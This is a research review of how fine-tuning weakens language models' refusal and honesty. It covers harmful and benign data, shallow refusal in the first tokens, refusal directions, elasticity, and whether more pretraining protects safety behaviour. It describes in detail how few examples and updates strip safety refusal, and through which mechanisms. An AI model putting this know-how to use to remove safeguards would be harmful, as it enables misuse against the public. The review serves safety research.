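Statisticians call an interaction removable if it disappears when the outcome is rescaled. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which two causes add up to determine the logarithm of an outcome. A regression on the logarithm shows no interaction between the causes, but a regression on the outcome itself shows a significant one. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology, in which two influences have additive effects on memory strength but seem to interact when researchers measure the share of items recalled. *Choice of phenotype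 scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of genes and environments, shows that any nonlinear rescaling of additive effects creates an interaction, which a large enough study will detect.

A one-point drop on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common screening test for dementia, represents a different amount of loss depending on the starting score. The ageing study *Cognitive lifestyle jointly predicts longitudinal cognitive decline and mortality risk* therefore converts the scores to an estimated underlying ability before comparing declines.

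Converting refusal rates is not always enough to measure reserve in a language model. Another model might have a mean margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. It refuses 97.7% of requests when undamaged, the same as the plain model, and 84.1% after two units of damage. Its refusal rate matches the reserve model's at every dose. But damage lowers its margins as much as it lowers the plain model's. It refuses more often than the plain model after damage because many of its margins were large to begin with. No analysis of refusal rates can distinguish this model from one with real reserve, so researchers have to measure the margins themselves.

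Researchers can directly measure a language model's margin, which is how strongly it prefers one response over another, whereas psychologists can only infer the strength of a memory. But a model that is more confident in general will have larger margins on every choice, so it helps to compare its margins on safety choices with its margins on ordinary ones.

No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove a crossover interaction, in which one model performs better than another when both are intact and worse when both are damaged. Daras and colleagues found a crossover between their English-only and bilingual models, so a ceiling effect cannot account for it. A difference in the spread of margins could still produce a crossover.

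If the only goal is for a model to keep refusing, a head start may be as useful as reserve. In the table, a head start protects refusal better at one unit of damage, but reserve protects it better at three.

### A decisive experiment

Publicly available models differ in size, pretraining text and post-training all at once, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing people with different amounts of schooling. Kremen and colleagues argue that only random assignment can show whether education or stimulating activity later in life protects people. The Collaboratory considers intervention studies the most direct test of reserve.

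McQuail, Dunn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cognitive Reserve in Model Systems for Mechanistic Discovery* that researchers who study animals can control their genes and surroundings. But testing changes the animals. Rats that are handled and tested throughout life become less anxious, and the testing may itself be a form of enrichment. With a language model, a researcher can make exact copies and give each one a different dose of fine-tuning or damage, so no test affects the next.

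Researchers would start with many models of the same size but with different random starting weights. They would randomly assign each model to plain pretraining or to one kind of richer pretraining: more text, more varied text, or text about safety. Every model would then go through the same post-training, with the same examples in the same order. If the models with richer pretraining had larger margins after post-training, they would have a head start. A second version could adjust the length of post-training until the groups' margins had the same mean and spread, but the models would then no longer all receive the same post-training.

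Next, the researchers would damage copies of each model at several doses, from none up to the point where plain models have lost most of their refusal. Random noise would let them control the dose precisely, and benign fine-tuning would show what happens in ordinary use. One dose would not be enough to tell the head-start and reserve models in the table apart, since both refuse 84.1% of requests at *d* = 2. A late but steep decline, which Stern predicts in people, would not be enough to show reserve either, because the head-start model also declines that way. At each dose, the researchers would record margins, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, honesty, ordinary skills and how far the weights had moved.

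They would also need several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for post-training and evaluation, which guards against chance results in those stages. Pretraining also involves chance, so each kind of pretraining needs several separate runs. Testing one model on a thousand requests measures that model precisely, but it cannot show whether another model with the same kind of pretraining would behave the same way.

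Dozens of pretraining runs are practical only for small models. A design that needs less compute starts every run from the same partly trained model and varies only the text that follows. The main comparison by Lu and colleagues does this with an amount of text equal to about 1% of what the model had already seen, so it doesn't show what the earlier text contributes.

Models with richer pretraining would show reserve if their mean margin fell less per unit of weight change than that of other models with the same starting margins. The reserve would be general if their ordinary skills also held up better. If only refusal held up better, pretraining would more likely have strengthened that one behaviour.

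## How do refusal and honesty decline when a model is fine-tuned?

Most experiments on fine-tuning start from one finished model and vary only the fine-tuning. They show how much refusal and honesty decline after a given amount of training and whether the decline is gradual or sudden, but they cannot detect reserve because pretraining stays the same. Most of the models have between 2 and 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

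### What researchers found in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. They defined the harmfulness rate as the share of responses that scored 5.

One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. People use both collections to make models more helpful, not to weaken refusal.

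Harmful examples did far more damage. After fine-tuning on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2. With a hundred examples, it reached 91.8% and 80.0%. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost refusal in general rather than just learned a few forbidden answers.

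Fine-tuning for more passes through Alpaca did not always make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues suspect that overtrained models also become worse at answering harmful requests. In all such measurements of harmfulness, a loss of competence can hide a loss of refusal.

### Refusal after harmless training

Later studies confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, but the size of the loss varies widely, even with the same data. Several research groups have used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions.

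Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on these problems. Its refusal of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five runs, but its refusal of harmless requests also fell, from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates, which reflects how differently the model treats harmful and harmless requests, shrank only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points. Most of the drop in harmful-request refusals therefore came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests in general, which a test with only harmful requests could not have shown.

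In the same study, a Llama model of similar size still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, but only 49.6% after the same training procedure with Alpaca.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) also found that fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm. It raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 3.3%, whereas training the model to summarise dialogues raised it to 23.4%. A Gemma model of the same size stayed below 3% after either kind of training.

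*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) reported much larger losses. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, and Gemma-2-2B with 39% to 46%. Training the Llama model on medical questions or general instructions had about the same effect.

These studies used different models, training settings and tests, so it is unclear which of the three explains their disagreement. The tests probably explain some of it, because the choice of prompts can reverse a result, as it did for Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Chance also affects the results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that five models fine-tuned on Alpaca in the same way varied in harmfulness. It also reports that GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests after training on Dolly but could give more toxic answers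 when it did not refuse.

The same examples can do different amounts of damage depending on how training weights them. The final answers make up about 5% of the text in the mathematics solutions, so ordinary training gives them about 5% of the weight. When Heimann and Jacob gave the answers as much total weight as the reasoning before them, the model afterwards refused 85.7% of harmful requests, compared with 81.0% after ordinary training, and did about as well at mathematics. Both cases count as the same amount of fine-tuning if it is measured in examples or training steps.

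### Gradual loss and collapse

Whether refusal declines gradually or sharply depends partly on how much of the model the training can change. Guo and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca using full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, a very common method that uses less compute. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives the attack success rate.

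| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Under full fine-tuning, refusal collapsed within the first 100 examples and did not decline further. With LoRA, both models became slightly safer at first, but the Llama model then lost much of its refusal as the dose increased.

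Full fine-tuning also damaged abilities other than refusal. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After such a broad loss, the model's attack success rate is weak evidence about refusal in particular. Under LoRA, the MMLU score was still 65% after 5,000 examples, so the rise in attack success rate to 44.8% is better evidence that refusal itself declined.

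Guo and colleagues gave some copies of the Llama model extra safety training until they complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a copy trained on 256 safety examples complied with 85.7% of the requests, more than the ordinary model did. A copy trained on about 10,000 safety examples complied with 59.6%. Both copies had perfect scores before fine-tuning, so those scores could not predict which would comply less often afterwards.

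Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal quickly, even with LoRA. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained five models on ten harmful examples each and measured the attack success rate on three test sets.

| Model | Weights | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 71–78% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 72–79% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 69–75% |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | 68–74% |
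| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 70–76% |

The largest model did no better than the others, though this dose may simply have been too strong to reveal a difference.

In 2024 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured how often it gave harmful responses. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. If every request without a harmful response counts as a refusal, the probit transformation turns the corresponding refusal rates into 2.2, 0.8, −0.7 and −1.2. The attack success rate rose most between the second and fourth updates, but on the probit scale the model lost about as much in the first two updates as in the next two. The figures are consistent with refusal margins that shrank steadily from the start, with the apparent collapse coming when many of them crossed zero at about the same time.

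Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found a slower decline in another experiment, in which they tested Llama-3.1-8B at intervals during ordinary fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose from 7% to 17% by checkpoint 200, 31% by checkpoint 700 and 41% by checkpoint 1,000. They do not specify the training data, so the experiment shows that refusal can decline gradually but not which data have that effect.

### Refusal in the first few words

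Developers spend a great deal of training on refusal, and a few updates can undo it. Qi and colleagues explain this by where in a reply the safety training acts. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. So

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the reply, given that opening)

Safety training can bring the probability of a complete harmful reply close to zero by reducing only the probability that the model begins one. Once a harmful reply has begun, the model would still continue it about as readily as before the training.

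Several results fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of the harmful requests. When the researchers made the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, begin with such a phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%. When they made the safety-trained version begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 42% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's probabilities most for the first few tokens.

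The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens of each response close to their original values. With the penalty, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After training on dialogue summaries it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model summarised almost as well as without the penalty.

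Safety training can be made to reach further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Qi and colleagues instead trained a model on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The model's safety behaviour withstood harmless fine-tuning better, but harmful fine-tuning could still break it.

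In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful code and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model's probability of opening with a refusal was at least 0.9, yet in 22 of them it began to refuse and then produced harmful content anyway. This happened on 83 of the 110 requests overall. The training had evidently changed how the model continued a refusal as well as how it began a reply. A researcher who measured only the margin at the first word would have counted many of these replies as safe.

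### Refusal in a few internal directions

Another explanation is that refusal depends on a few patterns in the model's internal activity, so a small change that happens to affect those patterns can severely damage refusal. This activity is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in those numbers. Earlier research traced refusal to a small set of directions.

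Guo and colleagues measured something similar in the weights by calculating, for each block of weights, which changes would most affect the model's refusals and which would most affect its answers to science questions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusal, compared with 27% for science. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusal in one part of the last layer was 11 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science answers.

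*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several refusal directions that fall into two clusters, one for unsafe or forbidden requests and one for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Strengthening any of them makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

### Overlap with the new task

A small target would be safe if fine-tuning never hit it. The third explanation is that learning a new task changes the same internal patterns that refusal uses. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri define

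interference = size of the change along the refusal directions / size of the whole change

where "change" means the change that task training makes to the model's internal activity. In the experiment in which the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%, interference rose from 0.12 to 0.46. Over the same period, the internal activity for harmful requests moved away from the original refusal directions.

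Correlation does not establish causation, so the more important test is to penalise changes along the refusal directions during training. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1% to 2% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples, and with 4% to 5% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Its mathematics accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 81.0% under ordinary LoRA. The method also differs from LoRA in other ways, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri varied the penalty alone too. The attack success rate was 41% with no penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest.

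A narrower version of the overlap theory is that refusal declines because of particular training examples, those that push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful examples would. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the 100 Alpaca examples that did so least. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after 100 random examples. Avoiding the examples closest to harmful ones helped, but most of the damage remained, so ordinary examples are enough to cause it. When the researchers picked examples a second way, one of the three models they tested refused fewer harmful requests than it did after training on random examples.

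The three explanations are compatible. The choice between refusing and complying usually appears in the opening words, a few internal directions may control that choice, and training on something else may disturb those directions. Some researchers also propose elasticity, the tendency of a post-trained model to return to its pretrained behaviour, which would explain why the disturbance so often makes the model comply.

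### Recognising harm and complying anyway

A model that complies with a harmful request may no longer distinguish it from a harmless one, or may still distinguish it and comply anyway. To find out which, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify harmful requests from the model's internal activity alone.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each, then used probes to check whether the models' layers still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In one test, the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests. Yet probes on the later layers scored above 0.97, meaning they had more than a 97% chance of ranking a randomly chosen harmful request as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. The scores were almost the same before fine-tuning.

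This shows that the information is still there, but not that the model uses it as before. Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each fine-tuned model and noted that the original safety mechanism may have changed. A probe might also detect the subject of a request, which any model has to represent to answer.

Guo and colleagues looked for signs of refusal inside the model by converting the activity at each layer into scores for possible next words, as though the model had to answer at that point. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. When the researchers copied the last layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 97% of the original margin between refusal and compliant words returned. But next-word scores come directly from the last layer,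 so the copy would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had begun. The layer-by-layer scores are better evidence that the refusal partly survives.

Other evidence also suggests that models can still recognise harm when they comply with harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that three models that process speech could still detect harm after harmless fine-tuning, though their attack success rates had risen from single digits to as much as 87%. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harm became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer, provided that researchers read it at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's experiment with ten harmful examples, the models' replies still scored 0.84 to 0.90 for awareness that a request was unsafe, on a scale where the best models scored 1.

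Studies disagree somewhat about how much of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues found that the signal remained but a stronger one overrode it, whereas Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found that harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and that the directions moved. The two teams used different measures and probably different data. Both results are compatible with a model that still represents harm, because representing harm and preparing to refuse are separate steps.

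Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns during pretraining what content is harmful, and that post-training connects this knowledge to refusal. If fine-tuning mostly breaks the connection, richer pretraining that only improved the model's knowledge of harm would not provide reserve, because that knowledge survives anyway. The richer pretraining would have to make the connection harder to break.

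### Honesty after fine-tuning

Honesty has no single measure comparable to the attack success rate. Researchers have studied wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and stated confidence, usually in separate experiments.

One form of honesty is calibration, which means that a model's answers are right as often as its confidence implies, for example 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes them less so even when they answer more questions correctly. Later fine-tuning therefore starts from a model that has already lost some calibration.

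**New facts and wrong answers.** In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether teaching a model new facts makes it more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each short factual question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

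The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and their presence did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had become worse. A simple equation described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set, and accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly. If half the training set is unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too.

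The model became less accurate even on facts it had always answered correctly before. After training only on unknown facts, it still got 95.6% of these right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. After training for just as long on well-known facts, it got 98.4% right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two explanations from later work. A model may respond to any unfamiliar question the way it learned to respond to unfamiliar questions in training, or training may make the new answers more probable even where they are irrelevant.

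Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the model still had the correct answer available when it gave a wrong one, so these errors need not be dishonest.

**Admitting ignorance.** Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, studied something closer to honesty in the ordinary sense. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and then asked it questions with false premises, which it should have declined to answer. It declined much less often than before fine-tuning. Yet a probe they had trained on the original model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones still worked on the fine-tuned model. This shows that the model still represents the difference in much the same way, which a newly trained probe would not show. The model's honesty also recovered within about 60 updates of further training, too few for it to have relearned which questions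 it could answer.

As in the findings on refusal, the model keeps the information but stops acting on it. After fine-tuning, it declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones by 23 percentage points on the false-premise test, by 14 on questions about things that do not exist, and by about 50 on two other tests. The size of the loss is harder to establish than for refusal, because the main results of Shi and colleagues do not include scores from before fine-tuning to compare with these.

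*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites results from the AbstentionBench benchmark, in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining questions they could not answer. That average covers 20 datasets but only two pairs of models.

Fine-tuning data that do not weaken refusal may still make a model less honest. A set of ordinary questions and answers contains no compliance with harmful requests, but every question in it gets an answer, never "I don't know". Most tests add to the pressure to guess because they give zero for admitting ignorance as well as for a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that does not.

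*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.25 if given with 50%. In one setting, standard fine-tuning made the average score 14.7 points worse, and a gentler method made it 9.1 points worse.

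Such changes are uneven. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 ways of calculating confidence in six models on three datasets and found that fine-tuning could change calibration considerably. In a ten-pass training run, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect) fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. Results also varied between runs with different random seeds.

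Some fine-tuning has little effect on truthfulness. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to make random choices with the right probabilities, and their average score on TruthfulQA hardly changed. The test used only 100 questions, so it could have missed a small decline.

### Whether honesty follows the same curve as refusal

Refusal can collapse within six updates. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers became more common only late in training, in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Calibration rose and fell from one pass to the next. This evidence suggests that honesty does not decline in the same pattern as refusal, but the comparison is weak because the studies used different models and measured the amount of fine-tuning differently.

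Refusal may also decline more abruptly than factual accuracy. If refusals share a few internal directions, one disturbance can affect nearly all of them together, whereas factual answers depend on thousands of separate associations of varying strength, which would fail one after another. Admitting ignorance may be more like refusal, since it is also a single kind of response to many different questions. Shi and colleagues' finding that it returns quickly also suggests this.

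Testing this would require measuring refusal and honesty in the same models at the same doses, which none of these studies did. They also did not measure a margin for honesty, such as how strongly a model prefers "I don't know" to its best guess. The largest gap is that they do not show whether harmless fine-tuning makes a model more likely to lie, by asserting something false when it has the correct answer available. They count only mistakes, unjustified confidence and failures to admit ignorance. Research on narrow training that produces broad misbehaviour comes closer to testing this, but it uses training data that demonstrate bad conduct.

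## Does a longer pretraining or a larger model protect safety behaviour?

The simplest differences between models are the amount of pretraining text and the number of weights. Developers have increased both for years. The best-known work on whether either protects refusal reports the opposite effect. If either did protect it, newer models would keep refusal better without anyone having planned for that.

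### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a post-trained model behaves like a stretched spring and tends to return to its pretrained behaviour under further fine-tuning. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, a post-trained model's tendency to return to that behaviour faster the further post-training has moved it.

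Their explanation starts from data compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of *p*, a program can use the model to store that token in log₂(1/*p*) bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a better model can compress text into fewer bits.

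Ji and colleagues therefore treat a finished model as a compressor of three datasets: the pretraining text (D₁), the much smaller set of alignment data from post-training (D₂), and the still smaller set of data from a later round of fine-tuning (D₃). Because the model has limited capacity, it cannot keep an ideal code for each dataset. It uses one code for the whole mixture, and each dataset influences that code in proportion to its size.

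The theorem describes what happens as D₃ grows. It uses two ratios:

k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

l = size of D₃ / size of D₂

When k is very large and l is very small, the growth of D₃ changes the compression of the two older datasets by unequal amounts:

change for the alignment data ≈ constant × k × change for the pretraining text

The ratio k can be large at plausible token counts. Suppose a small research model is pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and then trained on 10,000 alignment examples of 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens, so its k is 1.5 million. A company's model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and post-trained on 1 billion has a k of 15,000. Now suppose that the constant is 1 and that some fine-tuning makes the pretraining text take an extra millionth of a bit per token to store. The alignment data then take an extra 1.5 bits per token in the research model, which makes each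 correct token about 2.8 times less probable. In the company's model they take an extra 0.015 bits per token, which is barely noticeable.

The same proportion holds for two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, so a spring a thousand times as stiff stretches a thousandth as far. In the theory, a dataset's size corresponds to stiffness, and the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset corresponds to extension. The pretraining text is the larger dataset, so the model's predictions move much further from the alignment data than from the pretraining text.

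A shorter argument gives the same factor. A compressor that fits D₁ and D₂ as well as possible minimises their total file size, and a slight shift near a minimum hardly changes the total. If the shift makes the compressed alignment data larger, it must therefore make the compressed pretraining text smaller by about the same amount. The pretraining text has k times as many tokens, so its change per token is k times smaller. In this argument one dataset compresses better and the other worse, whereas in the theorem both compress worse. The argument also doesn't determine which dataset compresses worse.

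### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, but real training is sequential. After pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights to fit only the new data, so unless the developer mixes in some of the old text, nothing rewards the model for still predicting it. Neural networks that learn one task after another often lose the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Joint compression rules this out because the oldest and largest dataset always influences the result. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption as their main theoretical limitation, that the probabilities in each dataset follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution.

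A second gap matters more for reserve, because the theorem compares two datasets within one model, while a test of reserve compares two models. The formulas in the proof also give the absolute change for each dataset. With the alignment and fine-tuning data held fixed, the change shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k for the alignment data and 1/k² for the pretraining text. Doubling the pretraining text would therefore about halve the damage to alignment, and reduce the damage to pretrained knowledge even more. The theorem offers a reason why a model loses refusal before grammar, but the case that a model with more pretraining loses refusal faster than one with less rests entirely on the experiments.

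### Faster reversal in larger and longer-trained models

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models towards one behaviour and then towards its opposite. In the safety version, they trained each model on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The other version used positive and then negative film reviews. A separate model scored the outputs. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, the copies trained on the largest number of safe answers or positive reviews scored highest before the reversal, but then fell fastest and ended up lower than the copies trained on fewer. The scores then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models' resistance to moving away from their pretrained behaviour, which they were close to by then.

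They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights to test the effect of size. They tested the effect of longer pretraining on TinyLlama, a model of about 1 billion weights, using published snapshots from after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. In both comparisons, models with more weights or more training text lost their safe behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. The film-review test gave the same pattern for earlier snapshots, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights also rebounded on film reviews, so the effect occurs in large models too, but this single result doesn't establish that it keeps growing with size.

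Taken at face value, this result is the opposite of what cognitive reserve would predict. But Ji and colleagues measured the amount of fine-tuning by the number of examples, and larger models may change more because they learn more from each example. One of their checks fits this explanation. When they trained the Qwen models on negative reviews first and positive reviews second, the larger models again reversed more readily, so they may just learn faster, whether the new behaviour is good or bad. The slower decline later on adds little evidence, because a model that has already lost most of a behaviour can't lose much more of it.

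These experiments also used light safety training, with at most 10,000 examples in place of a developer's post-training. The results may not apply to models that have learned refusal far more thoroughly.

### Whether harmless training pulls a model back

Elasticity and fast learning should have different effects when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data. A model that only learns fast should move towards the new data, while an elastic model should also drift towards its pretrained behaviour, even when the new data have nothing to do with safety.

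Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found some sign of such drift. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions. For each example they calculated the gradient, which determines how training on that example would change the weights. They trained one copy of each model on the examples with the largest gradients and another on examples with gradients near the middle of the range.

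| Model and training examples | Distance from pretrained model (KL divergence) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large gradients | 0.14 | 18.4% |
| Qwen, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 5.8% |
| Llama, large gradients | 0.51 | 15.1% |
| Llama, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 4.9% |

Before this training, the attack success rates were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. The copies that ended up closer to the pretrained model had lost more of their refusal, as elasticity predicts. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the large-gradient examples pushed the weights back along the path that post-training had taken. They did so slightly more than the moderate-gradient examples in some parts of the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but no more in the middle layers. A more ordinary explanation is that many of the large-gradient examples asked for very short answers, whereas post-training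 had taught the models to answer at length, so learning a terse style may have undone some of the assistant's habits along with its refusals.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested its models for elasticity and found none. The study continued training post-trained models on harmless data meant to improve their abilities. Their rate of misaligned answers stayed roughly where it was at the end of post-training and did not return to its level at the end of pretraining. This held for every mixture of pretraining text tested.

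A model that returns to its old behaviour may not have returned to its old state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B in one direction and then in reverse until its behaviour scored the same as at the start. The probabilities the model gave to the first stage's training data still depended on how long that stage had lasted. A pull towards pretraining could produce the reversal, but it doesn't by itself explain why the first stage still has an effect.

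Elasticity therefore describes some experiments reasonably well but is not yet a general law. None of the three studies of harmless or reversed training varied the amount of pretraining text, so they do not test the TinyLlama result.

### Progressive sensitivity

Research on abilities gives stronger evidence that long pretraining can make a model fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took snapshots of OLMo-1B, an openly published model with about 1 billion weights, at different points in its pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction tuning. Before the tuning, later snapshots were always better. Afterwards, the snapshot from 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about the same as one from 1.5 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline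 at up to 3 trillion tokens.

Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, as pretraining proceeds, so snapshots from one run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore also trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They call this pattern progressive sensitivity.

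In the regression test for reserve, b2 is positive here because the model with longer pretraining starts out better, and b3 is negative because it loses more per unit of damage. With enough damage, it ends up worse than the model with less pretraining. Because the models' order reverses, no change of measurement scale can remove this crossover.

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple network of two layers, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But the network has to use larger weights to represent the feature, and noise in one layer does more harm when the weights in the other are larger. If the noise has size γ and the network has *d* inputs, learning the feature changes the error of the noisy network by about

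2*d*γ²σ − σ²

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 changes the noisy network's error by 1 − 4 = −3, a large improvement. Learning a feature of strength 0.2 changes it by 0.1 − 0.04 = +0.06, a slight increase. Late in training only weak features are left to learn, so further training continues to improve the undamaged network but makes the noisy one worse.

All these tests measure abilities. One of the instruction-tuning sets, Anthropic-HH, contains dialogues for training helpful and harmless assistants, but Springer and colleagues tested the tuned models on instruction following, reasoning and general knowledge, not refusal. Their perplexity tests show how well a model keeps what it learned in pretraining, whereas a model learns most of its refusal afterwards.

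### Learning rates and sharpness

Later work suggests that the amount of text may matter less than how pretraining ends. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied sharpness, or how steeply a model's error rises when its weights change. Sharpness takes too much computation to calculate exactly in a large model, so they estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs changed, nearly the same test that Springer and colleagues used.

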